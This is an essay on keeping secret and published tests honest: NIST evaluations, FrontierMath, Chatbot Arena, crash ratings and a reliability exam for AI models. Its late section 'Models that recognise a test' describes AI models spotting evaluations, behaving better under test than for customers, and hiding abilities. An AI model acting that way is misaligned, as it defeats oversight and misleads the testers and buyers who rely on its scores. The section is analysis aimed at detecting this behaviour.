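1. Validation. NIST runs the software on a few sample images and checks that it gives the same output as on the developer's own computers. These images are no guide to the real test. If the outputs differ, the developer can send a corrected version or ask NIST to carry on with the test anyway.
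2. Timing. If the software is too slow, NIST asks for a faster version.
3. Full evaluation on the hidden photographs. If the software crashes, NIST sends back whatever diagnostic information it has and asks for a repair. If the software tries to contact a server, NIST stops all the organisation's tests and deletes its reports.
4. Writing the report.
5. Publication.

In 2019, developers also had to show high accuracy in one-to-one comparisons before they could enter the search test (NIST, 2019).

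NIST's *Face Technology Evaluations* (2016, last updated April 2025) limits developers to one new algorithm every four months. Grother and colleagues explain that the limit saves computing time and slows down developers who would tune their software to the test data. Even if the photographs stay hidden, a developer can learn from each score whether its latest change improved its results on them. A developer could learn a lot this way from hourly scores, but very little from three a year.

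One edition of the search test used 30.2 million photographs of 14.4 million people. NIST tells developers what kinds of image to expect, such as mugshots and visa pictures, and points them to some public examples. It provides no training data because, it argues, customers almost always use face recognition software without retraining it. NIST's list of image types also includes pictures of sexually abused children, which it couldn't release under any policy because they are illegal to possess in most countries. A vendor can be tested on such images only if somebody else holds them.

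NIST reports error rates for each set of photographs and for particular groups of people, along with speed and memory use. It reissues the reports whenever another algorithm finishes testing, so that buyers can compare old and new. The main results page lists only each developer's two latest algorithms, so a developer that submits two worse updates will push its own better algorithm off the page. Reports on older algorithms go into an archive.

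### Rankings in advertisements, and vendors who stay away

Vendors may advertise their results if they add a sentence saying that NIST's results aren't an endorsement. IDEMIA Public Security's August 2026 press release announcing its first places doesn't include that sentence.

Vendors advertise their results in NIST's face recognition evaluation even when they don't rank near the top. Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* reports that Entrust rose from 289th to 178th place in one category and that an engineering director hopes to reach the top 100 soon. Other vendors compare themselves with a smaller group. ROC, an American company, promoted what Biometric Update's *ROC biometrics post 'best in the West' accuracy on latest NIST FRTE* calls the best accuracy in the West. That comparison leaves out some strong competitors, since developers from Kazakhstan,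 the United Arab Emirates and China held the top places in a one-to-one ranking described in Biometric Update's *Keyless debuts on NIST biometric face verification evaluation*. Keyless, a British company taking part for the first time, said it had beaten all its direct competitors in the category most relevant to its customers.

Choosing the category after seeing the results is much like switching outcomes in a clinical trial. It does less harm here because NIST publishes all the categories, and a buyer can look up the one that resembles its use. The agreement also lets a developer submit software that isn't on sale, which is a less visible problem, so a buyer impressed by a ranking should ask whether the product contains the algorithm NIST tested.

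Participation is voluntary, so a vendor's rank is relative only to others that chose to enter. Amazon did not enter Rekognition in the 2019 study. NIST runs every algorithm offline on its own Linux computers, which suits companies that sell self-contained software better than those that offer face recognition only as an online service. But an outsider can't tell whether an absent vendor found the rules awkward or expected a bad score. Contracts that require a NIST evaluation bring in vendors that want those contracts, but a shop can still buy an algorithm that NIST has not tested.

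### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST began to apply the same method to other kinds of AI. Its AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) has separate tracks for data providers and model providers. A data provider submits a dataset that others can't obtain and a task to perform on it, and learns how well leading models do. A model provider submits a model and learns how it compares with others on unseen data. In *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, NIST promises to protect both datasets and models as "controlled unclassified information", a US government category for sensitive material that isn't classified.

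This gives users a power they lack in the face recognition tests. A hospital or fire service could supply its own data, and so decide what counts as failure, while NIST ran the test. But in the early phases NIST will choose among data providers by how easy their tests are to add and how much difference they are likely to make. NIST's road map (2026) also has no rule to stop one company from supplying both a dataset and a model.

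NIST plans to develop the programme in four phases. In the first, it will accept very few new tests and models while it works out its procedures. It will add a wider variety of tasks in the second phase, greatly increase numbers in the third, and expand continuously in the fourth. It aims to eventually cover hundreds of tasks or datasets. A public leaderboard will show each model's name and its score on each task, with the uncertainty. The programme opened with three tests, in which the model receives images and text and replies in text. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives their size and scoring.

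| Test | Number of trials | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Control of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons | 641 | Mean squared error |
| Checking variants in the human genome | 10,000 | Average error rate |
| Recognising public safety emergencies in images | 3,000 | Detection cost function |

A detection cost function gives missed events and false alarms each a weight, then adds them together. Whoever chose the weights has already decided how many false alarms are as bad as one missed emergency. In face recognition, NIST leaves that decision to buyers.

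The first results provide little information about the market. At the launch, NIST had tested one model, listed in the overview as "Example Model 1", an open-source model from autumn 2025. The evaluation period began in August, but the overview lists no other model. NIST also warns against expecting scores on so few tasks to carry over to new ones.

Leading AI models will be harder to test this way than face recognition software. Their makers usually run them on their own computers, and customers use them over the internet. A tester who sends questions to such a model also shows them to its maker, so the questions stay secret only if the company doesn't keep them. Epoch AI, the research group that runs its own tests, avoided showing its questions to the Chinese company DeepSeek by running DeepSeek's model on another company's servers, as *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains. It could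 do this because DeepSeek lets anyone download the model.

### FrontierMath and OpenAI

A test can be secret from the public but open to one of the vendors. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI announced in November 2024, consists of original mathematics problems that typically take a specialist hours, and sometimes days, to solve. Epoch kept nearly all of them private to prevent contamination. But OpenAI had paid for the problems, and many of the mathematicians who wrote them didn't know about the funding.

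Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing. OpenAI would receive only the problems in that set. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the material with anyone else. It had also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement, and received it shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model. Epoch admitted that it should have been more open with the contributors.

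Critics discussed the arrangement in a LessWrong forum thread titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Epoch replied there that OpenAI had agreed not to train on the material, but only verbally. It added that OpenAI employees had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out", and that OpenAI supported the idea of a holdout set.

None of this shows that OpenAI trained on the problems. But a company can benefit from a test without training on it, for example by trying several versions of a model in private and releasing the one that scores best. OpenAI's competitors did not have that chance. OpenAI also tested o3 without Epoch, using a different method and possibly an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch later used 290. These differences could account for part of any gap between their scores.

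The holdout set lets Epoch check for contamination. If a model does much better on the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the 50 it lacks, somebody should ask why. The check isn't very sensitive, though. For a model that can solve 30% of the problems, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of the difference between the two scores is

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 250 + 0.3 × 0.7 / 50) ≈ 0.07

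so only a gap of about 14 percentage points would be clearly more than luck. By the contamination formula, the model would have to have memorised about a fifth of the 250 answers to produce such a gap. Epoch could improve the check by seeing whether other companies' models show the same gap, which would suggest that the 50 problems are simply harder.

FrontierMath is still in use, and OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a major correction in June 2026 left 338 problems, of which 12 are public.

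### Chatbot Arena and private testing

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor types any request, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer. Visitors bring new questions every day, so there is no fixed set to hide and a company can't memorise the test. Arena began as a university research project in 2023 and became one of the best-known rankings in AI.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that resembles chess ratings. If one model's score is *D* points higher than another's, it should win about

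1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

of their contests. A lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of the time, and a lead of 17 points about 52%.

Vendors could also test unreleased models under false names, see the scores and decide what to release. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4's release, or 43 including those on Arena's separate image leaderboard. Google had 10 on the main leaderboard. The researchers found none from academic laboratories. Most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclosed this.

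Researchers measured the benefit of private testing by entering two identical copies of one Cohere model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. A company that published only the higher score would have gained several places each time.

The operator, then called LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and that any company could test as many variants as capacity allowed. It also said that helping companies find their best model was good. Singh and colleagues had found that only some companies made much use of private testing, which is compatible with a rule that was open to everyone but few people knew about. LMArena promised to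 state the rule more clearly.

The two sides also disagreed about who received the data. When Arena sends a visitor's question to a company's own servers, the company can keep it. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models together received 8.9%. LMArena answered that the true share for open models was 40.9%. Much of this disagreement comes from definitions. Singh and colleagues counted another 29.7% for models that anyone can download but that aren't fully open source, which brings their total for open models to 38.6%.

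The data matter because future questions will resemble past ones. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the result couldn't be applied to Arena itself. That is a fair objection to the size of the gain, but practice on visitors' questions probably still helps with more of them. New questions therefore protect better against memorising answers than against training for the test.

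The model with the high score wasn't always the one customers got, either. Meta's entry for Llama 4 Maverick was an experimental version customised to appeal to human voters. Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made this clearer, and Arena added the downloadable version to the ranking separately.

### The best of 27

Singh and colleagues and LMArena agreed that publishing the best of several scores exaggerates a model's skill, but not by how much. Suppose a company tests 27 variants that are all equally good. Each score equals the true skill plus a chance error, and about 2.3% of scores will be more than two standard errors too high. The chance that none of the 27 is that lucky is

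0.9772^27 ≈ 0.54

so nearly half the time the best score is at least two standard errors too high. On average the excess is almost exactly two.

| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | In points, if the standard error is 5 | In points, if it is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

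The table explains most of the dispute. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points from 50 tests with 3,000 votes, which fits a standard error of 5. Cohere's two identical copies had margins of error of about ±21 points, which implies a standard error of about 11. With that standard error, choosing the best of 27 variants would add 22 points. So the size of the gain depends mainly on how many votes each variant receives.

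LMArena was right that chance could easily account for the 17 points between the identical copies. But that supports Singh and colleagues, who wanted to show that a company could profit from chance. Their simulations are less convincing. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, and about 50 points from 20 in another. Under the same assumptions as the table, the scores would need a typical spread of about 65 points in the first case and 27 in the second. LMArena said the researchers had picked the spread arbitrarily. Such a large spread would also have to come mostly from real differences between the variants, in which case the company would be choosing a model that voters really did prefer.

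New votes can remove the part of the gain that comes from luck. If Arena collected 2,000 votes on the winning variant before release and then 2,000 more, the new votes alone would give an unbiased score. An average of all 4,000 would keep half of the gain from luck.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to limit each company to a small number of private variants, perhaps three at a time, but Arena did neither. Under the policy from LMArena (2025), if a company had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, its model's score was provisional until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) extends this rule to every model with votes from before its release, but requires only "enough" fresh votes. A company that shows a model on Arena before releasing it must also confirm in writing that the public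 will get the same model. Companies can still test several variants privately, and Arena still shares the conversations with them. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules.

*Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's sales of private evaluations had reached $100 million a year. Investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in October 2026, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

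A company testing 27 variants one after another at NIST would need more than eight and a half years, and NIST would publish all 27 results.

### Checking a test that nobody can see

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to find mistakes in a test. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had found fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After completing the review, Epoch corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12, 42% in total. Companies had been quoting scores on the test for about a year and a half. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a summary of Epoch's posts, says the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

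If the recorded answer to a problem is wrong, a model loses a mark for solving it correctly. This makes little difference while models fail most of the test. As models improve, faulty problems account for a growing share of their apparent failures and can determine which of two strong models scores higher. Biased items are even harder to detect from outside. A set of questions might favour one company's style of answer, or a set of photographs might come from cameras that suit one algorithm, and only the test's owner could notice.

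An owner can release a sample to show outsiders what kind of test it is. FrontierMath has 12 public problems, and in a fingerprint test NIST gives developers public data similar to the real test data, which it keeps from them before, during and after the test. Somebody still has to check the sample for errors. One of FrontierMath's public problems contained an error that Epoch corrected only in January 2026, after several models had correctly answered the question as printed.

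Outside reviewers who promise confidentiality can see more of the test material, and they only need to check a sample. If 5% of the items are faulty, a random sample of 30 has a 79% chance of containing at least one of them, and if 42% are faulty it will contain about 13. The reviewers can't work for a vendor, and their work is expensive when each problem takes an expert a day. Epoch found that AI makes reviewing cheaper, but an owner who uses a company's model to review the test is showing that company the test.

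The owner can also publish items after retiring them. Outsiders can then check whether old scores were deserved without spoiling the current test. Vendors will practice on the old items, so the new ones must be different enough that this doesn't reveal the answers.

Mathematics tests can sometimes do without secret answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a test of 68 problems that no one had solved by August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget. The statements are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check the proofs. Anyone can inspect the questions, and there were no answers to leak when the test began. But once someone publishes a solution, later models can learn it, so fewer problems remain useful for testing as more are solved. Few other fields have questions that nobody can answer yet but whose answers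 a computer can check.

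## How vendors adapt to a published test: crash ratings

Crash ratings provide a long record of what vendors do with a test they know in advance.

When Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, published its first results in February 1997, carmakers attacked the test. The Transport Research Laboratory in England had crashed seven small cars. The Rover 100, a best-seller in Britain, earned one star, and the Fiat Punto, Nissan Micra, Vauxhall Corsa and Renault Clio earned two, according to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*. Roger King of the British carmakers' trade body said in The Independent's *Nice car* that cars were not built to these standards and "cannot possibly meet them". According to a columnist in The Independent, the industry also complained that Euro NCAP crashed cars at 40 mph when new official tests would use 35. Industry representatives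 claimed that the criteria were too strict for any car to earn four stars, then the top rating (Euro NCAP, 2010).

In July 1997 the Volvo S40 was the only one of 13 family cars to earn four stars. The result sheet from Euro NCAP (1997) describes good protection for the driver's head but only marginal protection for the chest and feet. The Independent's *The high road to disaster* reported that five other cars earned three stars, while the more expensive Mercedes C-class and BMW 3-Series earned two. The trade body had earlier claimed that no car could earn four stars. It now called the tests "trivial and misleading", partly because they ignored handling and braking, which was a fair criticism of what the stars covered.

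Five months is too short to redesign a car's body, so Volvo can't have built the S40 in response to the February results. The S40 showed that four stars were achievable with existing engineering. A suite owner who is told that a threshold is impossible can check the claim by testing the best products already on sale.

Carmakers had a commercial reason to adapt. Sales of the Rover 100 from January to May 1997 were 32% lower than a year earlier, though it was an update of an older car and may have been losing buyers anyway. The European Commission reports that the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars for protecting its occupants in 2001, and that the Renault Modus earned five stars in 2004, after some people had suggested this was too hard for a very small car.

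Carmakers improved protection for pedestrians much less than protection for occupants, who were their customers. The four-star Volvo had met the proposed legal limits in only one of four kinds of pedestrian test, and in that test at only three of six points on the car. Years later, when five stars for occupants had become typical, only one model had earned four stars for pedestrians and fewer than 7% had earned three. The Commission called the industry's response very poor and expected it to improve only when a new law came into force.

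### The small overlap test

By 2012 nearly every new car in the United States was earning a good rating in IIHS's moderate overlap test, in which 40% of the car's front hits a barrier. But drivers of these cars were still dying in frontal crashes. According to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023), about a quarter of the frontal crashes that killed or seriously injured them were small overlap crashes, in which only a front corner of the car hits something, such as a tree or another vehicle. An impact there often misses the main beams that absorb energy in a wider crash, so the structure around the occupants has to withstand most of the force.

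IIHS therefore introduced a test in which a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with 25% of its front, on the driver's side. At first only about 10% of vehicles were rated good, and 40% were rated poor. *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* (Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues, 2014) found that 13 carmakers had already redesigned models to do better in the test. Some had strengthened the structure around the occupants or made the area around the front wings absorb more energy. Others had added parts that catch the barrier and push the car sideways. By 2016 these 13 companies had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of which then earned a good rating.

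Nobody had yet checked whether the changes also protected the front passenger. IIHS engineers ran the same crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with good driver-side ratings. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the ratings the SUVs would have received for passenger protection.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Difference from the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Small enough to be normal variation |
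| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Structure almost identical, but the driver dummy's head slid between the airbags |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Small enough to be normal variation |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Much more intrusion into the cabin |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Much more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches more intrusion; the pillar holding the door hinges tore off |
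| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches more intrusion; the door opened |

When engineers removed the bumper covers, only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the two sides. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but their makers had probably used thicker or different metal on the driver's side, which an inspector could not have seen without a crash.

IIHS also ran its older, moderate overlap test on the passenger's side of the CR-V and the RAV4, and both did well. Becky Mueller, the engineer who led the study, attributed this to testing abroad. Carmakers sell many of these models around the world, and countries that drive on the left run the moderate overlap test on the right-hand side of the car. Only IIHS ran the small overlap test, and it hit only the left side, so the RAV4 protected only that side in a small overlap crash.

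IIHS was partly responsible for carmakers improving the driver's side first. It had chosen to test that side because every car has a driver and many have no front passenger. David Zuby, its chief research officer, said the carmakers' approach wasn't surprising. "In fact, we encouraged them to do that in the short term," he added, if it meant they could improve more vehicles quickly. That was reasonable for drivers, but more than 1,600 front-seat passengers died in American frontal crashes in 2014, and buyers couldn't tell from a good small overlap rating that it covered only the driver's seat.

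In 2017 IIHS began rating the passenger side and required a good or acceptable result for its highest award. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reported that none of the first 13 cars had a poor or marginal structure on that side, but two cars were rated marginal because the passenger dummy's head slid off the airbag and hit the dashboard. The following April, FenderBender (2018) reported good ratings for five of seven small SUVs, compared with one of seven in 2016.

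These groups contained different models, so comparing them doesn't measure the improvement exactly. Some of the improvement also came before the new rating. Mueller thought carmakers had paid attention when IIHS said in 2016 that it was considering a new rating, and had designed many of the new airbags for the IIHS test and for another the government was considering. By 2023 nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

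### Ratings and deaths

The best evidence that carmakers were not only learning to pass a test, as the passenger-side results could suggest, comes from Teoh and Monfort (2023), *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk*. For each driver-side rating, they divided the number of drivers who died by the number involved in frontal crashes reported to the police between 2012 and 2020. They then adjusted for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash.

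| Driver-side rating | Risk of death compared with a poor rating |
|---|---|
| Good | 12% lower |
| Acceptable | 11% lower |
| Marginal | 5% lower (not statistically significant) |

The figure of 12% probably understates what the redesigns did in the crashes they were meant for. Federal crash records don't identify small overlap crashes, so Teoh and Monfort had to count frontal crashes of every kind. If small overlap crashes cause a quarter of the deaths, and a good rating makes no difference in the rest, then the reduction in small overlap crashes would have to be

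0.12 / 0.25 = 0.48

or nearly half. This is only a rough guide, because stronger structures may help in other crashes too.

The figure could also be too high, because people chose their own cars and careful people may prefer highly rated ones. In particular, IIHS researchers have found that people in lower-rated vehicles wear seat belts less often, and Teoh and Monfort did not adjust for belt use. Both work for IIHS, which paid for the study, so the rating body was assessing its own test. However, they used government crash records, which IIHS doesn't control and other researchers can check.

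The near tie between cars rated good and those rated acceptable is awkward for IIHS, because a carmaker that spent money to move from acceptable to good may have improved its rating but hardly improved safety, as far as these data can show.

A later estimate from the same organisation is larger but less reliable. Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program*, compared deaths per registered vehicle in cars rated good with those in all other rated cars. For the driver-side small overlap test, the rate was 20% lower among people wearing seat belts and 25% lower among those who weren't. These gaps should be smaller than the earlier 12%, which came from comparing good cars with poor ones alone, but they are about twice as large. The most likely reason is that the researchers didn't adjust for the driver's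 age and sex or the vehicle's weight, as they acknowledge.

For the passenger-side test, their figures were 3% and 16%. They counted deaths among everyone in the front row, most of whom are drivers, so even a large benefit for passengers would barely show. Nobody has yet published a proper study of whether the passenger-side rating saved lives.

### General improvement, narrow improvement and cheating

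A vendor whose score rises may have improved its product in general, or only under the conditions of the test, as Toyota did with the RAV4. It may also have cheated, so that the product customers buy is not the one that earned the score.

Daihatsu, a Toyota subsidiary, cheated on side-impact tests, according to Insurance Journal's *Toyota-Subsidiary Daihatsu Rigged Safety Tests for 88,000 Cars* (2023). It cut a notch in the test cars' door trim to reduce the risk that the trim would break and leave a sharp edge when the airbag went off. The cars it sold had no notch. Toyota's *Notice of Wrongdoing by Daihatsu in Collision Tests* says that Daihatsu found a second case a month later in an internal inspection. In December 2023 an independent committee reported irregularities in another 174 items, affecting 64 models and three engines. Toyota's *Notice of Additional Procedural Irregularities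 by Daihatsu in Certification Applications* (2023) says that in some airbag tests Daihatsu used a different control unit from the one in its production cars. Daihatsu suspended shipments of every model it was making.

Cars had to pass these tests before they could be sold, and employees were under severe pressure to pass them. The committee partly blamed tight development schedules. Its chairman said that employees had to pass crash tests on the first attempt to save money by destroying fewer cars, according to AFP's *Toyota subsidiary to halt all shipments over rigged safety tests*. Yet most of the cars would apparently have passed without cheating. When Daihatsu checked them again, it found only one model, sold under two names, that might break the law, because its doors might not unlock properly after a side collision. An outside testing company confirmed the other results, but until then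 customers had no valid evidence of whether the cars met the legal standard.

A variant test can separate general from narrow improvement. It changes something about the published test that shouldn't matter if the product is really better, such as which side of the car hits the barrier. The share of the improvement that carries over is

gain on the variant / gain on the published test

Suppose a redesign cuts intrusion from 18 inches to 6 on the driver's side and from 18 to 15 on the passenger's side. The driver's side has improved by 12 inches and the passenger's side by 3, so a quarter of the improvement has carried over. This calculation needs results for both sides of the old design, but IIHS published passenger-side results only for the seven good-rated SUVs. We therefore can't tell from the 13-inch difference between the RAV4's two sides whether the redesign helped its passengers.

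The variant also has to be about as hard as the original. A car is never quite symmetrical, because the parts that hold the steering wheel and pedals also brace the driver's side. If every SUV had done worse on the passenger's side, the passenger-side test might have been harder. But the structures of the Tucson, the CR-V and the Encore held up about equally well on both sides, so a harder test can't be the main explanation.

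A variant is most informative when the vendor doesn't know which one to expect. Mays reported for the car-shopping site Cars.com that IIHS engineers picked which side of the roof to test at random. With a single test, this gave a carmaker that had strengthened only one side an even chance of failing. IIHS considered doing the same with small overlap crashes, but according to its *Small overlap front*, it now tests each vehicle on both sides. This protects passengers directly, but because the passenger's side is now part of the published test, its results can no longer show whether carmakers are improving anything that IIHS doesn't rate.

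Variant tests are not much use against cheating if the vendor supplies the product being tested. A Daihatsu with a notch in its door might have done well from several angles. IIHS guards against this by buying cars from dealers, but it also lets carmakers submit their own passenger-side results, which it audits occasionally. An audit would catch a specially prepared car only if IIHS bought the car it crashed.

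| | Score on the published test | Variant test | Published test on a product bought from a shop | Results in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General improvement | Rises | Rises | Rises | Better in many situations |
| Narrow improvement | Rises | Rises little | Rises | Better only in situations like the test |
| Cheating | Rises | May rise if the vendor supplies the product | Doesn't rise | No better |

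Field data, meaning results from ordinary use, are the slowest check but the hardest to prepare for. They can also hint at how far an improvement extends beyond the test conditions. In *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates*, Farmer (2005) studied collisions between two vehicles of the same type, comparing cars rated good and poor in the older moderate overlap test. According to Schumacher and colleagues' summary, the odds of death were 74% lower for the driver of the good car in head-on crashes, which resemble the test, and 34% lower in crashes of all kinds. The second figure is uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

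Field data also show risks that a test leaves out. A car that hits a fixed barrier has to absorb only the energy of its own weight and speed, so a light car can earn a good rating and still protect its driver poorly in a collision with a heavy one. This is one reason IIHS publishes death rates for individual models alongside its ratings, as it explains in *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines*.

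### Humanity's First Exam

AI companies can respond to a test in the same three ways. A model may become more capable, or it may learn the style of a particular benchmark, with contamination as the extreme case. A company may also submit a different model from the one it sells.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) used variants to measure how reliable AI models are on simple tasks. Their 544 questions are meant to be easy for people. One is to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variants that change names, clause order or picture details but need the same skill. Each model answered every question six times, without tools.

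The usual score is the share of single answers that are right. Kelly and colleagues also calculated the chance that a model would get a whole family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers in a row. For one question, if *c* of the six answers were right, the chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. This gives 1 for six right answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for fewer. The score for a family is the product of the scores for its four questions. A model that gives 23 right answers out of 24 therefore scores 96% on single tries and 33% for the family.

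The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% on the stricter measure. If their mistakes had fallen at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would have scored only

0.97^16 ≈ 0.61

They did better than that because each model's mistakes were concentrated on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half the shortfall came from questions a model got wrong all six times, and the other half from questions it sometimes got right.

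The stricter measure also widens the gaps between models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 trailed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 percentage points on single tries and by 29.4 points on whole families. The first gap may matter more to a customer who can check each answer, but the second is more relevant to someone who wants to leave a model unattended.

Requiring 16 right answers in a row lowers any score that isn't perfect, so the drop from 97% to 86% isn't evidence that companies had tuned their models to the test. The originals were as new to the models as the variants, and the 12 best models did about equally well on both. But some mistakes resemble the RAV4's weak side. In about 8% of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise and missed the changed detail. In one spatial-reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which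 accounted for 78 wrong answers, compared with 11 for the other three questions combined.

The exam may become a better check on tuning over time. Kelly and colleagues published 28 of the families and kept 108 private, which allows the same kind of comparison as FrontierMath's holdout set. If a future model improves on the published families but not on the private ones, its maker will have tuned it to the published part of the exam, as some carmakers strengthened only the driver's side when crash tests covered only that side.

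For every question, at least one model in a small panel had already answered wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail at everyday tasks. "Easy for people" also needs qualification. Individual volunteers got 91% of the original questions right, answering each one only once. Nobody knows how they would have done on 16 answers in a row, and they might well have done worse than the best models.

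Variants cost less in AI than in crash testing, where each one destroys a car, but they must be written carefully. Of 251 families that people had found easy enough, Kelly and colleagues discarded 115 because of ambiguous wording, wrong answers, grading problems or variants that had changed the task. A faulty variant can make a general improvement look narrow.

The exam also belongs to a vendor. Kelly and colleagues work at Google, which now holds the private questions, and a Google model graded the answers. There is little sign that this helped Google. OpenAI's models took the top two places, and an Anthropic model that reviewed the failures flagged only 3% of the wrong answers as possibly right. But the researchers also chose to count refusals as failures, since the questions are harmless, and only Anthropic's models had refused any. That rule is sensible for most users, but it was chosen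 by a competitor of Anthropic and lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on whole families from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in ordinary use. A car can't do this in a crash test, because metal bends the same way in a laboratory as on a road. A model can learn to detect tests because the questions often differ from real requests. They may be unusually tidy, describe an implausible emergency or offer an obvious temptation to misbehave.

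The result would resemble Daihatsu's notch, in that the model would behave one way in the test and another way for customers, even if nobody at the company intended it. Buying the model as an ordinary customer wouldn't expose the problem, because the tester would get the same model as everyone else. Most variants of the test questions wouldn't expose it either, because a question with different names and numbers still looks like a test, so the model could behave well on every version.

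The problem is most serious for tests of conduct, such as whether a model is honest or stays within its instructions. Recognising a test doesn't help a model solve a hard equation, though the model might hide an ability it has. Testers can make tests of conduct look more like real work, or vary the signs that give a test away and see whether the behaviour changes. They can also compare a model's behaviour in tests and in ordinary use.

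That last comparison needs field data, which are harder to get for AI than for cars. Teoh and Monfort could check IIHS's ratings against police reports and government records of deaths, which carmakers didn't control. Most records of what an AI model did belong to the company that runs it or the customer that uses it, and many of the model's mistakes leave nothing that anyone would think to report.

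## Revising and retiring a test

Field data can also show an owner that people are still dying in ways its test doesn't measure, so the test needs changing. An owner may revise or retire a test when nearly every product passes it, when some items are faulty, or when scores no longer match how well products work in ordinary use.

A test that nearly everything passes doesn't help a buyer choose. IIHS stopped rating children's booster seats in 2024 because most of those on sale were earning the top rating, according to IIHS (2025). Products may get worse once nobody checks them. This risk was smaller when IIHS dropped its roof test, since a similar federal standard still applied. An owner can also keep an easy test as an entry requirement. Nearly every new car does well in the small overlap test, but IIHS still requires a good rating in it for its safety awards.

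Scores that don't match real injuries are harder to notice. In August 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping a test of how side airbags might harm someone sitting out of position. PolicyRisk's *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026) reports that nobody had shown a correlation between the test's results and real injuries, and that the results were difficult to reproduce. Yet NHTSA believes the test has achieved its safety goals, according to TÜV Rheinland's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)*. If the results never tracked injuries, it is hard to know whether the test prevented any.

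When IIHS designed a new whiplash test, its researchers tested seats from 36 vehicles at three impact speeds and looked for measurements that correlated with injury rates, according to *4 SUVs Get Top Rating in New IIHS Whiplash Protection Test*. They found several at 20 and 30 mph, so the new test uses both speeds.

### IIHS and the rear passenger

IIHS can decide on its own to change a test. In December 2022 it updated its oldest crash test, the moderate overlap test. Most vehicles earned poor or marginal ratings when the test began in 1995, and by 2022 all vehicles were earning good ones. But in vehicles from model year 2007 onward, people wearing seat belts in the back had a 46% higher risk of fatal injury than those in the front. IIHS (2024) attributes this gap to safer front seats rather than more dangerous back seats. Carmakers had improved the airbags and belts in the front, where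 the test had its only dummy, but had rarely done the same in the back.

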